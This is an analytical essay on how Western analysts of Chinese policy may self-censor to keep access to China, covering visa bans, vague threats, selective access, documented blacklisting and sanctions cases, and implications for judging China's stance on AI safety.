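# Access Dependence and Self-Censorship among Western Analysts of Chinese Policy

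## What analysts of China need from China, and what counts as self-censorship

Western governments, companies and newspaper readers get much of what they know about Chinese policy from foreign university researchers, think-tank staff, journalists and consultants. Many of these analysts need to visit China, talk to people there or use Chinese records, and the Chinese state can stop them. Scholars have argued for decades about how this affects the analysts' work, and whether readers can rely on them to say unwelcome things about China.

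In this debate, access means the ability to enter China, meet people there, use its archives and databases, and partner with its institutions. An analyst is access-dependent if their work or standing relies on access that the Chinese state can withdraw. Self-censorship means withholding or altering a topic, finding or opinion for fear of consequences, without being ordered to.

### What China can withdraw

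Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, describes field sites, archives, databases and partnerships as "revocable permissions". Different analysts hold different permissions:

- Visas matter to everyone who travels. A foreign correspondent without one has no posting, and a doctoral student may have no dissertation. A working group of USCET (2026), the US-China Education Trust, reports that China has denied visas to some American scholars because of the nature of their work.
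- Interviews matter most to political scientists, anthropologists, journalists and think-tank staff. Truex, in *Researching China in Hard Times* (2024), passes on anecdotal reports that a Western affiliation can be enough to make people decline, and that those who do talk are more guarded than they were a decade ago.
- Archives matter most to historians, who often have no substitute for the documents inside.
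- Databases serve academics and consultants alike. In 2023 foreign users of CNKI, China's largest database of academic papers, lost its theses, conference proceedings, census data and statistical yearbooks, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). The same restrictions reached Wind, a financial data service, and Qichacha and Tianyancha, which hold company records that consultants use.
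- Chinese co-authors and partner institutions matter to academics with joint projects and to think tanks that run regular talks. The Washington think tank behind CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange* holds two series of unofficial dialogues with Chinese counterparts, one on foreign policy and one on science and technology.
- Conference invitations and meetings with senior officials matter to think-tank staff and well-known professors, partly for the information and partly for the standing that comes with being received.

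People told The China Project that they had carried on with their research after the 2023 database cuts, and Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* cautions that the headlines left out finer points. But the same article describes an old habit in the field of downloading anything useful at once because it may be gone next time. Most of the people Radio Free Asia (2024) interviewed, including a former analyst at the German think tank MERICS, would not say how they get their data for fear of losing more access.

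The best-known example involving journalists is disputed. A 2013 column in The Washington Post repeated a New York Times report that Bloomberg had dropped an investigation into a billionaire's ties to Chinese leaders, and that its editor in chief had argued for keeping reporters in China. The editor denied this and said the investigation was still active.

China can also reward people with access. *What China experts have to do to get on Beijing's visa 'whitelist'* (Stone Fish, 2019) quotes a Chinese official who described a plan to give multiple-entry visas to people who spoke well of US-China relations, promoted engagement and overlooked human rights abuses. The account comes from one anonymous official, who declined to show the list.

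Job titles are only a rough guide to who is exposed. James Leibold, an Australian scholar of Xinjiang and Tibet, says he has tenure, no family in China and a method based on published Chinese documents. He wrote this in an essay with two ethnographers whose work depends on long stays among the people they study (*Censorship and Sinology in the Era of Chinese Neo-Authoritarianism*, Asian Studies Association of Australia). An analyst with relatives in China risks more than losing access. Exposure also varies by subject. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found comparatively little disruption among scholars in Japan who work on Chinese literature, thought and philosophy.

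Any analyst can speak more freely by giving up access, but will then have a narrower view of China and may know less about it. A whole generation once had to work without access. In USCET's *Event recap* of a session on fieldwork, the Harvard historian William Kirby recalled years when foreigners studied the mainland from Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations grants that official media give real signals about the leadership's thinking, but points to the Western experts on the Soviet Union who watched the Kremlin so closely that they missed what Soviet society was about to do.

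### Four behaviours with one name

People who argue about self-censorship often mean different things by it. The announcement for *Self-Censorship Among China Hands*, a 2018 CSIS panel discussion in Washington, grouped together modified research, changed conclusions and silence on current issues. It helps to distinguish four behaviours: choosing words carefully while in China, avoiding a topic, staying silent in public, and changing a finding.

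James Millward, a Georgetown professor who studies Xinjiang and had great difficulty entering China for more than a decade, gave an example of careful wording in The New Republic's *The Other Political Correctness*. When a translator at a conference in China cut his reference to President Xi Jinping's foreign policy, Millward let the cut stand, which he compared to being polite in someone else's house. Many scholars would defend him, arguing that what people say in a Beijing seminar room need not affect what they publish in English. Several respondents made this defence in Greitens and Truex's (2020) survey of 562 academics, *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*.

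The defence is weaker when the careful wording appears in published work. Minxin Pei, a political scientist in California and a firm critic of the Communist Party, told The New Republic that he avoids the word "collapse" in his writing and prefers "unraveling", because describing a process is safer than predicting an event. The new wording keeps his criticism but omits a forecast, so a reader who wanted to know whether Pei expected the Party to fall would be slightly worse informed.

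Greitens and Truex report that all their respondents objected to changing a finding. Readers treat a finding as evidence, so an altered one misleads them about China and about what the research showed.

People disagree about whether avoiding a topic counts as self-censorship, partly because outsiders can't tell whether a scholar avoided it out of fear or because the research wasn't feasible. One American graduate student told The New Republic that she no longer touched anything overly political about the Chinese state and would do nothing to endanger a future visa. A historian in the same article often heard senior people steer younger ones away from sensitive subjects so that they could keep their visas. Andrew Nathan of Columbia University, whom China has refused visas for years, also turns students away from some of these subjects, such as power struggles among the leaders, because he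 says nobody can get the data. In Japan, 43.2 per cent of the scholars whom Ito and colleagues surveyed said they consider political sensitivity when they advise graduate students, and their reasons could include both fear and feasibility.

The dispute over scholars' public silence is about what they owe people outside the university. Carrico (2018), in *China Studies between Censorship and Self-censorship*, makes the harshest case against silence. China was holding hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang, in camps, and the detainees included Uyghur professors. Carrico wrote that, by comparison, foreign academics' wish to avoid visa trouble was "the epitome of narcissistic self-absorption". The reply is that newspaper commentary is optional, so a scholar who publishes an honest journal article but declines to write an opinion piece has hidden nothing, especially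 if the piece would have been outside the scholar's subject. That seems right about the individual scholar, but it is less reassuring for a public that reads newspapers and not journals.

The need to protect Chinese sources arises in all four. Nathan also chairs one of Columbia's research ethics boards, and said he would probably reject a student's plan to interview dissidents in China because it would endanger them. In The College Fix's *China scholars agree 'self-censorship is a problem in the China field'*, Truex said that protecting a source is simply good research ethics. Rachelle Peterson of the National Association of Scholars, a conservative group, accepted the duty in the same article but wanted scholars to weigh it against their obligation to describe China accurately.

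Leibold and his co-authors define self-censorship as controlling what one says and does to avoid negative repercussions. The definition doesn't specify who would suffer those repercussions. If a Chinese interviewee would be in danger, few would blame the analyst for leaving something out. But the omission can still make the analysis less reliable, because the reader lacks the missing fact whatever the motive, though leaving out a village's name does much less damage than leaving out the conclusion.

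In The China Project's podcast *Is there really an epidemic of self-censorship among China scholars?*, Truex argued for calling self-censorship "censorship", because the pressure comes from an authoritarian government and the term "self-censorship" blames the victim. This is a fair point about responsibility, but readers still need to know whether the pressure has changed the analysis.

### The dispute of 2018

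Complaints about self-censorship on China go back at least to 2002, when Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, compared Chinese censorship to an anaconda coiled in a chandelier. The issue became a public dispute in the United States in September 2018, when the journalist Isaac Stone Fish wrote in The New Republic that American universities had an "epidemic" of self-censorship on China. He drew on more than 100 interviews, many of them anonymous. He conceded that there was no good way to measure how common the behaviour was, and that he had yet to meet an American academic who claimed that offending Beijing had ruined his or her career.

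On 23 September a Washington Post editorial took up the charge. It argued that America's leading experts often stayed silent as the regime grew more repressive because they feared being denied visas, worried about upsetting university administrators and were concerned for Chinese colleagues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, quoted the editorial in its notice for an event on 22 October and asked, "Where is the evidence?" At the event, Truex presented the survey he and Sheena Greitens had run. Four days later they both presented it at CSIS, whose announcement described the debate until then as one of anecdotes and personal testimony.

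Inside Higher Ed covered the survey's results when the authors presented them at the American Political Science Association's annual meeting, some weeks before the Post's editorial. The survey was therefore not a response to the editorial, which brought the results to a larger audience.

Truex, himself a China scholar, tweeted that he was tired of journalists accusing the field of caving in. Jennifer Ruth and Yu Xiao, two professors at Portland State University, argued in a 2019 article for the American Association of University Professors that the problem lay less with academics than with administrators who wanted Chinese students and money. When Ruth was about to publish a critical article on a joint degree programme with China, two administrators worried about pending contracts and asked whether she could sign it as an "independent scholar", but she published it anyway.

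Neither side has changed its position much. In 2024, Truex still called the charge against the field as a whole a "false narrative," while an opinion piece in The Washington Times (June 2026) argued that the most visible China experts are often the ones Beijing considers "safest." The dispute is hard to settle partly because the best evidence can't be observed. One respondent to the Greitens and Truex survey saw plenty of published work that was very critical of China but added, "What I can't know is how many pieces were never submitted for review."

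### Why the question matters for AI

Most of this argument has concerned Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and the Party's hold on power, but it also comes up in a newer field, artificial intelligence. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, including misuse for weapons and loss of human control over the systems. Scientists disagree about how likely such harm is, while Western analysts of China disagree about how seriously China takes the risk.

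Engagement-oriented analysts read Chinese concern about AI safety as real enough to support cooperation, while sceptics think talk of it mainly serves political control, national standing or industrial policy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, leans towards the first reading but gives evidence for both. Leading Chinese computer scientists had warned of catastrophe in papers and joint statements. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also dealt with food and drug safety and biosecurity. In support of the sceptical reading, the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a document that seems to be about runaway AI may be about something else. The "safety/security evaluations" in China's early rules on algorithms were meant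 to catch politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' rights. Signing the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on the risks of advanced AI, also secured China a place in the negotiations, whether or not its leaders shared the worry.

Foreign governments have to act on one reading or the other. If analysts overstate Chinese concern, a government might share safety methods or restrain its own developers and get nothing back. If they understate it, it might pass up cooperation that China was offering. Sheehan thought binding agreements unlikely even in 2024, but saw room for narrow technical work of the kind that led the United States to share safeguards against accidental nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. Such work depends on both sides recognising a common threat, and softened analysis would mislead governments about whether China does.

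The pressure would favour describing China as a responsible power that worries about AI, because Beijing welcomes that account more than one that treats safety talk as cover for censorship. Stone Fish's anonymous official listed promoting engagement among the things that earn a visa. But this incentive does not show that any analyst gave in to it. An analyst may favour engagement because the documents support it, and much of what Sheehan cites is public, so a sceptic with no plans to visit China can check it. AI safety is also not among the subjects that The New Republic found to be most sensitive, such as wrongdoing by Chinese leaders or the Party's right to rule. Testing the charge of softening requires looking at what these analysts stand to lose and what they have published. A favourable judgment cannot count as proof by itself, because an analyst who found real concern in China would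 then be unable to report it without appearing to self-censor.

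## How vague threats and selective access could distort honest work

Chinese officials seldom tell a foreign analyst what not to write. If the need for access changes what analysts publish, it does so mostly because they guess at what is dangerous to write, or because China chooses what to show them. Perry Link described the guessing in *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay for The New York Review of Books that ChinaFile carries in full.

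### The snake overhead

Link contrasted Chinese censorship with the Soviet system, in which a large bureaucracy enforced handbooks of forbidden phrases. The Chinese Communist Party never published such handbooks, he wrote, and left each writer and editor to judge how far to go. Those who go too far risk dismissal, prison and, for Chinese people abroad, separation from their families. Most people are never punished, but they live with what Link called a "dull, well-entrenched leeriness" and in time stop noticing it. He compared the censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier, which hardly ever moves while everyone below adjusts to it.

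His main example was the arrest in 2001 of two sociologists, Gao Zhan, a legal resident of the United States, and Li Shaomin, an American citizen, during research trips to China. The police accused them of spying by collecting "internal" documents. Plenty of other scholars collected such documents, some of which were on sale in bookshops, and nobody bothered them. Link did not know why the police had picked these two, and he argued that this kind of vagueness helps the state in four ways:

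- It frightens more people. Scholars who know why Gao was arrested can check their own work and relax, while those who don't know must suppose that they could be next.
- It makes each person give up more. In the 1980s the authorities punished some people with long hair for "spiritual pollution" and ignored others whose hair was just as long, so the only safe course was to be careful about everything.
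- It draws out confessions. When Li asked why he was under arrest, his captors told him that he knew the reason himself. A prisoner who has to guess may reveal things the police had never heard of.
- It lets officials choose their targets. If a rule forbids something that everybody does, officials can arrest whomever they like and point to the rule.

Few foreign analysts will ever be interrogated, so the spread of caution to more people and subjects matters more for them. Link's evidence for this spread was a set of stories. After the 2001 arrests, a young professor cancelled a research trip although she worked on the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't think her topic was the problem, but she didn't know what was. In 1999 a large American news organisation invited a leading scholar to discuss Falun Gong, a quasi-religious movement that the Party was suppressing, on television. Nobody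 had threatened him, but he declined because he wanted to keep doing fieldwork in China. In *The Long Shadow of Chinese Blacklists on American Academe*, Link tells a similar story about a woman historian who turned down the PBS NewsHour.

Link himself found it harder than it should be to contradict outright anything Beijing calls a fundamental principle, such as that there is only one China. He wrote that specialists who keep these taboos in mind for long enough come to feel that breaking them would be rude to another culture, although the taboos come from a political party. He named none of the friends in his stories, and he ended the essay by admitting that the threat he described had influenced him through them.

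That admission is candid, but it means readers can't check the stories. Link conceded that the effects are hard to measure, partly because scholars may not notice that they are censoring themselves. An earlier version of the essay, in *Scholars under Siege* (Link, Madsen and colleagues, 2002), put the loss from Gao's interrupted research far below the loss from everything other scholars dropped after watching her case. He may well be right, though nobody has counted what those scholars dropped.

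In *Life On a Blacklist*, Link (2025), whom China barred in 1996, describes a Princeton student who gave up a summer internship with Human Rights Watch after hearing of his ban, although he told her an internship was far too minor to matter. A doctoral student who wanted to write about Chinese democracy took his advisers' advice and chose another topic. Link still doesn't know why China barred him. His friends have suggested it was because he gave two dissidents a lift to the American embassy in 1989, or because he chaired a group that housed exiles. A student trying to learn from his case would draw a different lesson from each explanation. Political scientists call such cautionary tales "control parables". Stern and Hassid (2012) report in *Amplifying Silence* that coercion touches far fewer than one in a hundred Chinese journalists and lawyers, and they asked what keeps the rest in line.

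Link is less convincing when he says that the vagueness is deliberate. In 2013 an official at the Chinese embassy in Washington invited him, all expenses paid, to a forum the Ministry of Culture was hosting in Beijing. The official withdrew the invitation on the day Link posted his passport, and Link guesses that somebody had forgotten to check with the Ministry of State Security. Ministries that don't talk to each other can make unpredictable decisions without anyone planning it. The result is much the same for the analyst, but poor coordination is weaker evidence that Beijing has a policy of shaping foreign research.

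He told The Wire China in 2025 that he would keep the metaphor, but that it now applies more inside China than outside. He had earlier worried that the problem it describes was spreading abroad.

The damage may depend on who is reading. Link says China specialists use a kind of professional code, in which they call the killings of 1989 an "incident" and replace "Taiwan independence" with "cross-strait relations". Colleagues know the code and are rarely misled, but students and the public don't know it and may conclude that Taiwan independence is hardly an issue. Some of these terms also have innocent uses. "Cross-strait relations" covers trade and tourism too, so readers can infer little about a writer's motives from the phrase alone.

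### How much a vague rule deters

Link's claim that vagueness frightens more people holds only under certain conditions, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an analyst could write about 20 topics and values access to China at 100 units. One topic is dangerous, and writing about it carries a 50 per cent risk of losing that access.

If the rule is clear, the analyst knows which topic to avoid. Writing about it has an expected cost of 50, so the analyst drops it unless it is worth more than that, and writes freely about the other 19. If the rule is vague, any of the 20 could be the dangerous one. Each then carries a one-in-twenty chance of a 50 per cent risk, which is 2.5 per cent, and an expected cost of 2.5. What happens next depends on how much the analyst gains by speaking and on how accurately he or she judges the risk:

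| Value of speaking on a topic | Topics dropped under a clear rule | Under a vague rule, risk judged correctly at 2.5% | Under a vague rule, risk imagined to be 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

When speaking is worth 2, a vague rule silences the analyst completely, as Link would expect. When speaking is worth 5 and the analyst judges the risk correctly, the vague rule backfires, because the analyst now writes about everything, including the one topic that officials minded. The rule would silence this analyst only if he or she believed the risk was more than 5 per cent, at least double the actual risk. So Link's argument holds only if analysts place little value on speaking or overestimate the risk.

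"Low" here means low compared with what the analyst could lose. A doctoral student whose whole career depends on fieldwork might put the loss at 300, which makes the expected loss from each topic 7.5, and would stay silent even when speaking was worth 5. Speaking is worth little to a scholar in a television interview outside their main research, but the central finding of a book may be worth years of work. If the mechanism is real, analysts should decline interviews and leave opinion pieces unwritten well before they alter their findings, a pattern that the Falun Gong story fits.

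Calfee and Craswell (1985) found a similar result for vague laws in general. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, they showed that uncertainty about where a legal line lies can make people too careful or not careful enough. In the version of their model with a fixed penalty K, a person who takes risk x gets a benefit B(x) and faces a chance F(x) of punishment. The expected payoff is B(x) − K·F(x), so the person stops taking more risk where B′(x) = K·F′(x), the point at which the benefit of slightly more risk equals the penalty times the added chance of punishment.

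If foreign analysts of China thought that praise and criticism were equally likely to lose them a visa, F′ would be close to zero and softening their criticism would gain them nothing. Vagueness can push them towards kinder judgments only because they are fairly sure that Beijing dislikes criticism, even though they don't know how much is too much. The Tang historian didn't know even which views were safer, so the only precaution she could take was to stay at home.

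*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a newer model of who would speak out and who would keep quiet. Each person has a level of dissent they would like to express and a degree of boldness. The authority has a level of dissent it tolerates, a capacity to watch people, and a severity of punishment. When every breach brings the same punishment, people whose views the authority tolerates say what they think. Those with somewhat stronger views express only as much dissent as the authority tolerates. Those with the strongest views speak out anyway if they are bold enough, because they would find staying quiet worse than the punishment. These results still hold when people can only roughly estimate how the authority will behave.

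Losing a visa is close to this kind of flat punishment, since an analyst either keeps the visa or loses it. Daymude and colleagues give the example of a government that restricts press access for any reporter it finds antagonistic. If the model fits, many fiercely critical books about China would be poor evidence that the field is free of pressure, because the fiercest critics would have written anyway, while moderate critics would have stayed silent. If the punishment instead grows with the offence, mild critics say what they think and the strongest critics tone themselves down.

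In *Being Blacklisted by China, And What Can Be Learned from It*, James Millward (2011) thought scholars' fear of being refused visas was exaggerated. China had refused visas to him and others who contributed to a book on Xinjiang, and he reported that colleagues were avoiding topics and pulling papers from collections as a result. He argued that the book caught officials' attention because its editor had approached the Chinese embassy and a Chinese scholar had denounced it. He saw no sign that the security services were combing American journals for people to ban. He went on to publish more sensitive work and later got visas. He advised scholars to publish in English academic outlets without worrying, though he thought commenting in the mass media was riskier.

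A later survey points the same way. *Teaching Chinese Politics in the New Cold War* found that 50 of 144 teachers feared that their course content might cost them a visa, while two had had trouble getting one. This gap doesn't prove that the fear is excessive, because if caution keeps people out of trouble, few will be refused and the danger will look smaller than it is. Millward was also writing before Xi Jinping came to power, so an analyst today would have little evidence for choosing the right number in the example above.

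### Pressure through other people

An analyst who has stopped caring about visas may still have friends in China. *Relational Repression in China* (Deng and O'Brien, 2012) examines how local officials use relational repression, which means putting pressure on someone through relatives, friends or colleagues, against protesters. In 2005, villagers in the eastern province of Zhejiang camped outside a chemical park that was polluting their land. Officials listed the people in the tents, looked for their relatives and acquaintances on the public payroll, and sent them to persuade the protesters to stop. Officials could suspend the pay of those who failed, remove them from their posts or even have them prosecuted.

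The persuasion failed. The camp grew to about 30 tents, and the villagers let officials remove them only after the county promised to close all 13 factories. Deng and O'Brien attribute the failure to weak ties between the persuaders and the protesters, and to the persuaders' belief that they would be punished only for failing with close relatives. By that logic, an analyst with parents or in-laws in China is much more exposed to pressure than one who knows a few professors there.

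The police use a milder form on Chinese people who live abroad. Link's 2002 essay quotes Kang Zhengguo, who estimated that "hundreds and thousands" of returning Chinese had been called in for chats in which the police asked whether they wished their friends and relatives well. People usually call this being "invited to tea", meaning that the authorities question or warn someone under the guise of a casual chat. Link could not confirm Kang's estimate, but he had heard about a dozen such stories from his own friends. One friend, a critic of the government living in the West, went home under a false name to see her sick mother. The police threatened her over tea and snacks while everyone pretended it was a social call. Back in the West, she followed the rules they had set, including not telling anyone about the threats.

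The police may not need to say anything to a foreign analyst. The analyst knows that a harsh article could hurt a Chinese co-author or university host, and leaves something out to protect that person. Tenure doesn't remove that motive, so the state can influence even analysts who would gladly risk their own visas.

### Why a temporary refusal may restrain more than a ban

Link says that being on a blacklist has made him freer, and quotes a farmers' proverb that dead pigs aren't afraid of hot water. In 2015 the Dalai Lama's office proposed a small meeting with American China scholars. Many wanted to come, but hosting it meant risking a ban, so they asked Link to host because he was already blacklisted.

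In the example with 20 topics, an analyst who is permanently banned has no access left to lose by publishing the next article. A temporary refusal leaves the full 100 at stake and probably raises the analyst's estimate of the risk, because it shows that someone is paying attention. Hope of readmission also gives officials something to bargain with. They can be quite specific when they want something in particular. One official wrote to an American barred over *The Tiananmen Papers*, a book of leaked documents, and hinted that an apology might help.

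Link describes two assistant professors who had trouble getting visas after a conference on Xinjiang. At interviews in Chinese consulates, officials advised them to be more careful about what they said and wrote. Both were furious, but they had tenure decisions coming up and neither would speak publicly. One later got a visa. China refused Millward, let him in during 2007, refused him again in 2008 and 2009, and then relented. He says that he and his fellow contributors became more outspoken during those years, but more guarded when talking to Chinese scholars about Xinjiang. Seniority may explain why he responded differently from the assistant professors, but these few cases aren't enough to establish that.

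### Bias without any fear

A fearless analyst can still misjudge China, because the people and documents within reach are not a representative sample. In another example with invented numbers, an analyst wants to know whether Chinese officials take a certain risk seriously, and 100 insiders could offer a view. Forty of them think officials do, and half of those 40 are willing to talk to foreigners. The other 60 think officials don't, and only a tenth of them will talk.

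The analyst therefore hears from 20 people who say yes and 6 who say no, so 77 per cent of those interviewed are in favour, when the true level of support is 40 per cent. Nobody has lied, and the analyst has reported the answers accurately. Longer fieldwork wouldn't help, because a hundred more interviews gathered in the same way would have the same bias.

The size of the error depends on how willing each group is to talk relative to the other. The true odds are 40 to 60, but the first group is five times as willing, so the odds among people who talk to the analyst are 200 to 60. If the first group were only twice as willing, it would make up 57 per cent of those people. If the doubters were more willing to talk, the analyst would overestimate their share instead. An analyst who knew the two rates could correct for them, but people who decline an interview don't usually explain what they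 would have said.

Even an honest analyst may hear an unrepresentative set of views, because Chinese institutions may put forward people whose message suits them, or because people who worry about a problem may be keener to discuss it abroad. Analysts who use only published Chinese sources can be misled too. Ito and colleagues cite evidence that Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from peers have led scholars inside China to censor themselves, and a foreigner who relies on those scholars' articles will miss what they left out.

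China can also choose which analysts to let in. If the official whom Stone Fish met was describing a real plan to reward friendly China-watchers with visas, recent visitors would be friendlier on average than those who hadn't visited recently, even if none of them had changed their writing to get a visa. An editor looking for someone just back from Beijing would then be choosing from a group that was friendlier to China than analysts as a whole.

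### Missing evidence and how to report it

Messingschlager treats China's revocable permissions as a system of control and stresses that their limits are hard to see in advance. Secrecy law is one reason. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, widened the definition of spying to cover documents and data bearing on national security and interests, and a 2024 revision of the state secrets law added a category of "work secrets". Rules on sending data abroad have made ordinary research files a legal problem. Access to databases and the material in them can also change. CNKI, a database of academic papers, restricted foreign users in 2023 but was back by April 2024 for the University of California's libraries. Courts deleted decisions they had once put online, and the statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment figures in August 2023.

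Messingschlager calls the result patterned missingness, meaning that gaps in the evidence depend on how politically sensitive the missing material is. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Messingschlager cites a study by Vincent Brussee, who found that only about 80 per cent of links to Chinese policy documents still worked after two years. Random losses would shrink the collection without biasing it, but Brussee found that openness varied with whether a policy concerned citizens' daily lives or national security. Anyone who counted the surviving documents to see what the government cares about would partly be measuring what it is willing to show.

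Messingschlager wants researchers to save dated copies of what they find and to treat disappearances as evidence, since a deleted court decision may show what officials now consider sensitive. He also proposes that published studies carry an access-and-constraint statement, a short note on what access the researchers had and lacked and how this shaped their evidence. It might say that an archive was closed, that interviews took place online, or that the researchers withheld details for someone's safety. Readers could then tell whether researchers had looked for something and not found it or had never had the chance to look. He hopes that such notes would also calm the quarrel over motives, in which people suspect scholars with access of having been bought and scholars without it of holding a grudge.

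The notes would create risks, mostly for Chinese sources. A statement that a certain county archive opened its files in a certain month could lead the police to the archivist. Messingschlager accepts that full disclosure would often be unethical and asks only for enough to let readers judge the evidence. But the more sensitive the subject, the less a researcher can safely disclose, so the notes would have the least detail where readers most need it. They would also miss much of what Link describes, because an author can report that an archive turned down a request but is much less likely to report having been too nervous to make one.

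### Pressures in the other direction

Some China scholars think repression makes the field more critical. A subject the state tries to hide looks important, and academics build reputations by discovering things others don't know. A closed archive or a deleted file can attract researchers who would have ignored it had it been available. The effect is strongest for those who can study the subject from outside China, using satellite images, leaked papers or saved web pages.

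A ban can also improve an analyst's reputation. When Chinese border officers cancelled the visa of Elliot Sperling, a scholar of Tibet, he called it "my Chinese Communist Party Human Rights Award", as China Digital Times records. Link says that he gets more credit for his ban than he deserves, including from a student in California who jumped off a skateboard to congratulate him. In the example with 20 topics, suppose that such admiration made up for 40 of the 100 units an analyst loses from a ban. The expected loss from writing on each topic would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, and an analyst who gained only 2 from each would now write about all of them. Few doctoral students could count on that much admiration, and it wouldn't restore their access to archives.

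An analyst who escapes the pressure does not necessarily become more accurate. Link's 2002 essay gives the example of Gordon Chang, a lawyer who had spent years introducing American businesses to China. Chang said that Westerners talked privately about corruption and bad loans while publishing bland, overly optimistic reports. He gave up his practice to say so openly in *The Coming Collapse of China*, but the collapse he predicted has not happened in the quarter century since.

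## Documented cases of bans, sanctions, detentions and withdrawn publications

In most of the documented cases, China punished someone. These cases prove that the threat is real, but the target had usually already published something unwelcome, so the cases provide little evidence about whether other people censor themselves. There are fewer cases in which somebody withheld or withdrew work, and most of them involve a publisher, a university or a news company rather than an individual analyst.

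### Refused visas

The most famous refusals of entry are those of Andrew Nathan and Perry Link, who edited *The Tiananmen Papers*, and Link's is often wrongly attributed to the book. The New York Times wrote in an editorial that China had kept both men out since the 1990s for publishing it, but it came out in 2001. Link dates his ban to July 1996, when border officers at Beijing airport turned him away despite his visa. He had been to China six times since the 1989 massacre and had spent the summer of 1994 there running a language course. He suspects that he was banned mainly for giving two dissidents a lift in 1989, and that officials waited because he was then running the Beijing office of the US National Academy of Sciences, whose goodwill China wanted.

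Nathan describes three bans in Carnegie Council's *Banned in China, with Andrew J. Nathan* (2018). The first came in the late 1970s, after his then-wife published a book about Mao's widow. The second, from 1995 to 2001, followed his preface to *The Private Life of Chairman Mao*. The third, which he had expected, followed *The Tiananmen Papers*. Consular staff left his application undecided until the conference he wanted to attend was over, without ever stamping it as denied.

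Both men kept writing as before. In December 2002 Link wrote to Zhu Rongji, then China's premier, asking to come and work on the language course. The Chinese official who had leaked the Tiananmen documents got the letter to Zhu. He later told Link by phone that Zhu thought China should admit him if he was a genuine scholar, and that the Foreign Ministry had no objection, but that the Ministry of State Security had refused "Link and the 17 others". If this second-hand account is right, a friendly diplomat can't promise an analyst a visa, however the analyst behaves, and the letter hinting that an apology might help another American barred over the book looks like a poor offer. Link says he would make concessions for something like a parent's death, but otherwise prefers staying on the blacklist to changing what he says.

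One American exchange organisation cancelled a trip when China refused to admit Nathan, and he thought that was the right thing to do. He told later organisers that he would join only if they promised to do the same, and they usually chose not to invite him. As a result, American delegations travelled without one of the field's best-known critics, and Chinese officials didn't have to ask them to exclude him.

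The second well-known group contributed to *Xinjiang: China's Muslim Borderland*, a 2004 volume edited by Frederick Starr. Millward, one of the contributors, says that the book did not deal directly with human rights or terrorism. A state academy in Xinjiang translated it for restricted circulation and added a preface claiming that it offered a theoretical basis for one day dismembering China. Contributors then had trouble getting visas, whatever they had written about, and so did a scholar who was only mentioned in the introduction. The press called them the "Xinjiang 13", although some of them never applied for a visa in those years.

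Millward's case comes closest to a scholar making a concession. In 2006 the Chinese ambassador asked, through the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, for a letter explaining the book. Millward wrote two pages saying that the book was no threat to China and that he did not advocate a separate state in Xinjiang. He received a visa in 2007, and a Bloomberg article later left the impression that the letter had earned it. He rejects this, because the letter stated what he already thought and China refused him again in 2008 and 2009. He credits the National Committee, which had told the Chinese Foreign Ministry that its delegation would not travel without him.

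His publications support his account. In 2006 he published a study challenging Beijing's claim that international Islamist terrorism was behind unrest among Uyghurs. He later argued in an article that official propaganda and limits on the media had contributed to the panic and violence during the 2009 riots in Urumchi, Xinjiang's capital. He got a visa a few months after the article appeared.

Millward is more critical of universities. Georgetown's president and provost wrote letters supporting his visa applications, but he could not get the university to press the embassy after each refusal. When he asked to join Georgetown's regular delegation to the Communist Party's training school, he was told this was a "non-starter". Chinese authorities also stopped a course he was due to co-teach at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Georgetown never received an explanation. Millward doesn't believe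 money was the main reason for the university's caution. He thinks a large university could have got the visas quickly by suspending its exchanges.

Officials are occasionally more direct. Robert Barnett, a Tibet specialist at Columbia, had visa problems after he was warned to lean more towards China's side, according to a 2011 Bloomberg investigation excerpted in Facts and Details' *BLACKLISTING U.S. PROFESSORS IN CHINA*.

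Hong Kong now denies visas to scholars too. Ruwitch (2023) reported for American public radio on Rowena He, a historian of the 1989 protests who taught at a university there. While she was on a fellowship in Texas, the Hong Kong government rejected her application to renew her work visa, and the university then ended her contract. The historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom told Ruwitch that such cases would make people think twice about applying for jobs in Chinese history in Hong Kong. He may be right, but it is hard to measure how many people decide not to apply.

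Journalists offer a better comparison, because two news organisations faced the same pressure at the same time. In 2012 Bloomberg reported on the wealth of Xi Jinping's extended family, and The New York Times on the wealth of the family of Wen Jiabao, then premier. China blocked both organisations' websites. In December 2013 ChinaFile reported that about two dozen of their journalists still lacked visas to stay past the end of the year. Most eventually received them, but the Times reporter Austin Ramzy had to leave in January 2014.

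According to Nathan, the Times responded by "doubling down" on investigations, while Bloomberg's editor in chief killed a finished story by its reporter Michael Forsythe on the wealth of the Chinese elite. Bloomberg suspended Forsythe for allegedly leaking details of the episode, and he moved to the Times, which published the story. Nathan attributes the difference to what each company sold. Bloomberg earned most of its money from financial data terminals, many of them in China, whereas the Times's Chinese website was already blocked and had little left to lose. Nathan was an outsider speaking from memory, and Bloomberg's editor denied dropping any investigation. If Nathan is right, the threat to Bloomberg's sales mattered more than the threat to its reporters' visas.

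### Sanctions

China announces sanctions publicly, which makes them easier to document than visa refusals. On 22 March 2021 the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, and China retaliated the same day by sanctioning ten people and four organisations. Those sanctioned included five members of the European Parliament and its human rights subcommittee, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. China also sanctioned MERICS, a Berlin think tank and one of Europe's largest China research centres. It barred everyone on the list from entering China and accused them collectively of spreading lies, without saying which MERICS publication had caused offence.

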